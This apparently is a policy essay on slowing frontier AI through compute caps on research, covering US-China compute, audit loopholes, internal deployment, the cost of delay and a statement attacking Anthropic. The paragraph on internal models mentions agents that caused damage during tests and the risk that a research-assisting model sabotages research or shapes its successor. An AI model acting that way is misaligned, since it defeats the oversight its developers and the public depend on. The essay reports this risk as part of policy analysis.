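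Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States' lead over China in months matters less than its computing power, which is about nine times China's. As AI does more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments.

A simple calculation partly supports Parrack. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and America has 9. If American companies use 15% of theirs for capabilities research, they use 1.35 units. If China uses 66%, the share in Larsen and Dean's example, it uses 0.66 units, so America still uses about twice as much. But if four American companies split their 1.35 units equally while China puts all of its research into one project, each American company has about 0.34 units, roughly half of what the Chinese project has. Parrack also considers this possibility and the danger that export controls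 fail.

The United States can probably accept a temporary cap, but it can't assume that it could keep one for many years. The gap between public models was only about three months in December, which leaves less room for error than the August estimate. A longer slowdown needs an agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the two countries lead a group of governments in limiting large training runs and dangerous research, while people keep using today's safe applications. They devote much of their plan to verification because the two countries don't trust each other.

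Rivals inside the United States are an easier problem, since one federal law could bind them all. Public disclosures would also let a company show its competitors that it had slowed down, which should make them more willing to do the same.

### Loopholes, revenue and models kept inside

Another objection is that nobody can reliably separate research from serving customers. A company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with its public model, and the work would look like ordinary customer use. Some customers' contracts also forbid the company from keeping their conversations, so an auditor would have no transcripts to read. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try pacing sooner or later but complains that nobody knows how to implement it.

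Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough for companies under strong pressure to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of all computing power, the hypothetical company could use 210,000 chips for research instead of 150,000. Its three-month training run would then take almost nine months instead of a year, so most of the slowdown would remain. The August plan would also bar companies from buying AI-generated data from outside, and would protect whistleblowers.

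Under the cap, the hypothetical company earns about $2.9 billion more a year, which it could spend on better models. At $30,000 per installed chip, that buys about 96,000 chips, but only about 14,000 of them could go to research. The extra revenue matters little while the cap lasts, but once it ended, the company could switch its enlarged stock of chips to research and cause a burst of progress. The AI Futures Project worries about such a burst if an international agreement collapses.

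Keeping models internal doesn't remove the danger, as Anthropic acknowledged in its response to Axios. The agents that caused damage over the summer did so during tests, and a model that helps with research could sabotage it or influence how its successor behaves. A compute cap limits how much research a company does with its models, but not which model it uses. The best response is to combine the cap with a deployment lag and embedded evaluators. Under a lag, the public might even get a new model before the company used it for research, giving outsiders some chance to find its faults first. Hubinger favours blocking internal deployment over reallocating compute. But a strict lag would also keep the newest models from safety researchers, and every exception for them could create another loophole.

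### The cost of delay

Slower progress could also lead to more deaths by delaying cures. IFP says more advanced AI might bring new cures. Amodei, who expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The plans reduce this loss by leaving existing models in use. Under a cap, a hospital or drug company would have access to more computing power and would lose only the benefits that require better models. Suppose those benefits would save 10 million lives a year, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. A one-year delay would then save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 800, or 0.125 percentage points.

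The moral disagreement about delay depends mostly on a factual one about danger. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 25% needs to believe only that a year of extra work would reduce it slightly to support a delay, while someone who puts it at one in a thousand would consider a delay not worthwhile even if it removed the risk completely. The disagreement also depends on whether companies would use the year well, which is why Amodei insists that pacing mustn't be "an empty exercise."

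In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (quoted in josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). But a cap on research would address only some of the majority's concerns. It would not reduce electricity use if the chips kept running for customers, and it could speed up job losses by making existing models cheaper.

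### The MisAnthropic Statement

Amodei's call for pacing didn't win over many of the longest-standing advocates of a slowdown. In November, shortly before Anthropic's planned IPO, some of them signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company."

The signatories include the leaders of the campaign group PauseAI; Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and Anthony Aguirre, who wants to prohibit AGI. Guillaume Verdon also signed, although in 2023 he used his accelerationist account, "Beff Jezos", to tell founders to keep effective altruists off their boards. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also names Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, as a signatory. Émile Torres, who criticises both doomers and accelerationists,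 and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed as well.

Verdon and Soares, whom the labels "boomer" and "doomer" would put on opposite sides, could both sign the statement because it combines two complaints. It accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", which angers people who want restraint, and of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which angers accelerationists. Many in both groups also distrust a company that gathers power while claiming to act for everyone's good.

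The alliance is unlikely to extend to legislation, because the statement doesn't propose any. Anthropic could answer the first complaint by supporting a strict legal cap on its own and its competitors' research. PauseAI might welcome that as a start, but Verdon would have more reason to object.
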